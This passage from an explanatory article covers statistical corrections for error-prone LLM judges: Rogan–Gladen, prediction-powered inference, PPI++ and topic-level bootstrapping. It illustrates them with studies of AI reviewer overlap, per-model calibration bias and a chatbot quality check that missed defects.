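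Finally, claims from the same explanation are not independent. If a model's explanation of interest rates is wrong, several of its claims on that topic may conflict with another text, even if its explanation of vaccines is fine. If each topic contributes 20 claims and the correlation between verdicts on the same topic is 0.1, the standard formula for clustered samples implies that 1,000 claims carry as much information as about 345 independent ones.

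Resampling by topic, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for this. If a test has 50 topics, a program draws 50 from them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each topic's explanations and claims together. It recalculates the corrected difference between audiences, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Each round should also redraw the labelled calibration claims, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too.

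### Overlap among AI reviewers

A study of peer review illustrates the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, in part to measure how often two reviewers make the same criticism. The researchers split each review into single criticisms and paired each one with every criticism from the paper's other reviews. They counted a pair as similar if both criticisms were about the same fault in the same part of the paper.

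There were 65,704 pairs, too many to label by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged them. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and correctly passed 91 of the 94 others. The sensitivity was therefore 87.1% and the specificity 96.8%, which gives

$$\pi=\frac{p-0.032}{0.840}$$

| Reviewers | Judge's rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
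| One human, one AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction almost halves the lowest rate and leaves the highest unchanged, because this judge's two kinds of error cancel out when the rate is about 20%. By the judge's uncorrected verdicts, AI reviewers overlapped with each other about 3.5 times as often as human reviewers did. The correction raises that ratio to about six.

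The conclusion that AI reviewers overlap more is fairly safe, since the intervals are far apart. The factor of six is less secure, because the estimate for two humans depends heavily on the three pairs that GPT-5.4 wrongly called similar. With four such errors, the corrected rate would have been about 2.1%, and with two it would have been 4.6%. The interval for two humans reaches zero, so nearly all the apparent overlap between them could be false alarms. Kim and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, redrawing the judge's error rates each time and setting any corrected rate below zero to zero.

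The calibration set contained 85 pairs of AI criticisms and 79 pairs with one AI and one human criticism, but none with two human criticisms. Kim and colleagues assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on pairs of human criticisms, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption". The AI reviewers followed a fixed format with a claim and supporting quotations, while human reviewers wrote freely, so the style changes between AI and human pairs much as it does between audiences. The corrected overlap would be zero if the judge's specificity on human pairs was 94%, and about 5.8% if it was 99%.

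The mix of calibration examples may also bias the correction. Of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, 27 (29%) concerned the same part of a paper and differed only in the fault described, which makes them easy to mistake for similar pairs. By the judge's labels, only about 9% of the dissimilar pairs from two humans were of this kind. If most false alarms come from these harder pairs, the correction subtracts too much from the human rate. An audience test would have the same problem if it calibrated its checker on unusually difficult claims.

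### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs sensitivity and specificity separately. Prediction-powered inference needs only the checker's average error. People label a random sample of *m* claims, and the tester subtracts the average difference between the checker's labels and theirs from the checker's overall rate:

$$\hat{\pi}=p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{checker}_j-\text{person}_j)$$

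Suppose the checker flags 8.6% of 2,000 claims as contradictions. In a random sample of 200 claims of the same kind, it flags 17 and people flag 4, so it overstates the rate by 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 8.6% gives a corrected rate of 2.1%.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled claims to have the same average error as the rest. Random sampling ensures this, but adding planted contradictions to the sample would change the average, so they must be left out. Rogan–Gladen allows the calibration set to contain any proportion of contradictions, provided that the checker is as accurate on each kind of claim as it is in the real test.

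PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, chooses how much weight to give the checker. It can set the weight to 0 and use only the human labels, so a poor checker does little harm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight uses the data as efficiently as possible. It also proves that the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than even ordinary prediction-powered inference unless the checker is perfect.

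One test compared the methods on people's choices between answers from two chatbots, using 10% of the choices for calibration and hiding the rest. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless. The judges were weak, with a *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. The uncorrected intervals were narrow, but for some pairs of chatbots they never contained the true value.

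Even PPI++ can't get much out of a checker when contradictions are rare. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-\rho^2(1-m/N)}$$

Here *N* is the total number of claims and ρ is the correlation between the checker's labels and people's. Arawjo advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2 and recommends at least 0.4. The illustrative cross-audience checker, with a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.93 and a true rate of 2%, has a ρ² of 0.15. By the formula, 200 human labels plus the checker's verdicts on 2,000 claims are equivalent to about 232 human labels.

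These methods work better for measuring coverage. If 60% of claims are really entailed, and the checker recognises 94% of them and correctly rejects 90% of the others, ρ² is 0.71. The same 200 human labels would then be as informative as about 550. Lee and colleagues find the same pattern for the Rogan–Gladen correction, which improves most on human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%. However, none of the seven judges they tested on choices between chatbot answers was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone.

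### When a correction makes the result worse

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by *J*, so it also magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. A mistake of 2 percentage points becomes 2.5 points if *J* is 0.8 and 20 points if *J* is 0.1. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with judges whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the correction's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

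Wide intervals at least warn the reader. Reusing one calibration for different models can produce a result that is precise and wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Mistral Large judged the answers, with these results:

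| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using a shared calibration for both models made an already wrong result much worse. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated the difference between the two.

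Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference in *J* between models before trusting a shared calibration. But passing this check doesn't guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

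Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased when the true rate changes, which would allow a tester to calibrate once and apply the result to new topics. They add that the length or style of a response may break the assumption behind this, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. Explanations for a pupil and for an economist differ in both length and style. Two models explaining the same thing to the same pupil may also differ in these ways, so ranking models by invariance requires calibrating for each model as well as for each pair of audiences.

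At the other extreme, a checker may report nothing. *Catching One in Five* (June 2026), by Zhang, Wang and Lei, studied the automatic quality check of a chatbot that takes food orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 distinct defects in them. When the observed rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction returns zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate. This case is extreme because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. But a checker that finds no contradictions between what different audiences are told has the same problem, unless tests with planted contradictions show that it can detect them.

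Zhang and colleagues also warn against mixing units. They estimated that the check caught about a fifth of recurring kinds of defect and used that figure to correct a rate per conversation turn, but they call this correction only a rough illustration. Likewise, a sensitivity measured on single claims does not apply to whole explanations.

When contradictions are rare, a tester can avoid most of these problems by having people read every claim that the checker flags. In the illustrative cross-audience test, the checker would flag about 171 of 2,000 claims, and careful readers would confirm 34. This removes the false alarms, whatever their rate in each register, so the only remaining errors are the contradictions that the checker missed. Dividing the confirmed rate of 1.7% by the sensitivity of 0.85 corrects for these and gives the true rate of 2%. None of these studies tested this shortcut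 on explanations for different audiences, but it follows from the error model. The tester still needs to plant contradictions in each pair of registers to measure sensitivity, because a checker that misses more conflicts in simple language would make the explanations for pupils look more consistent than they are.
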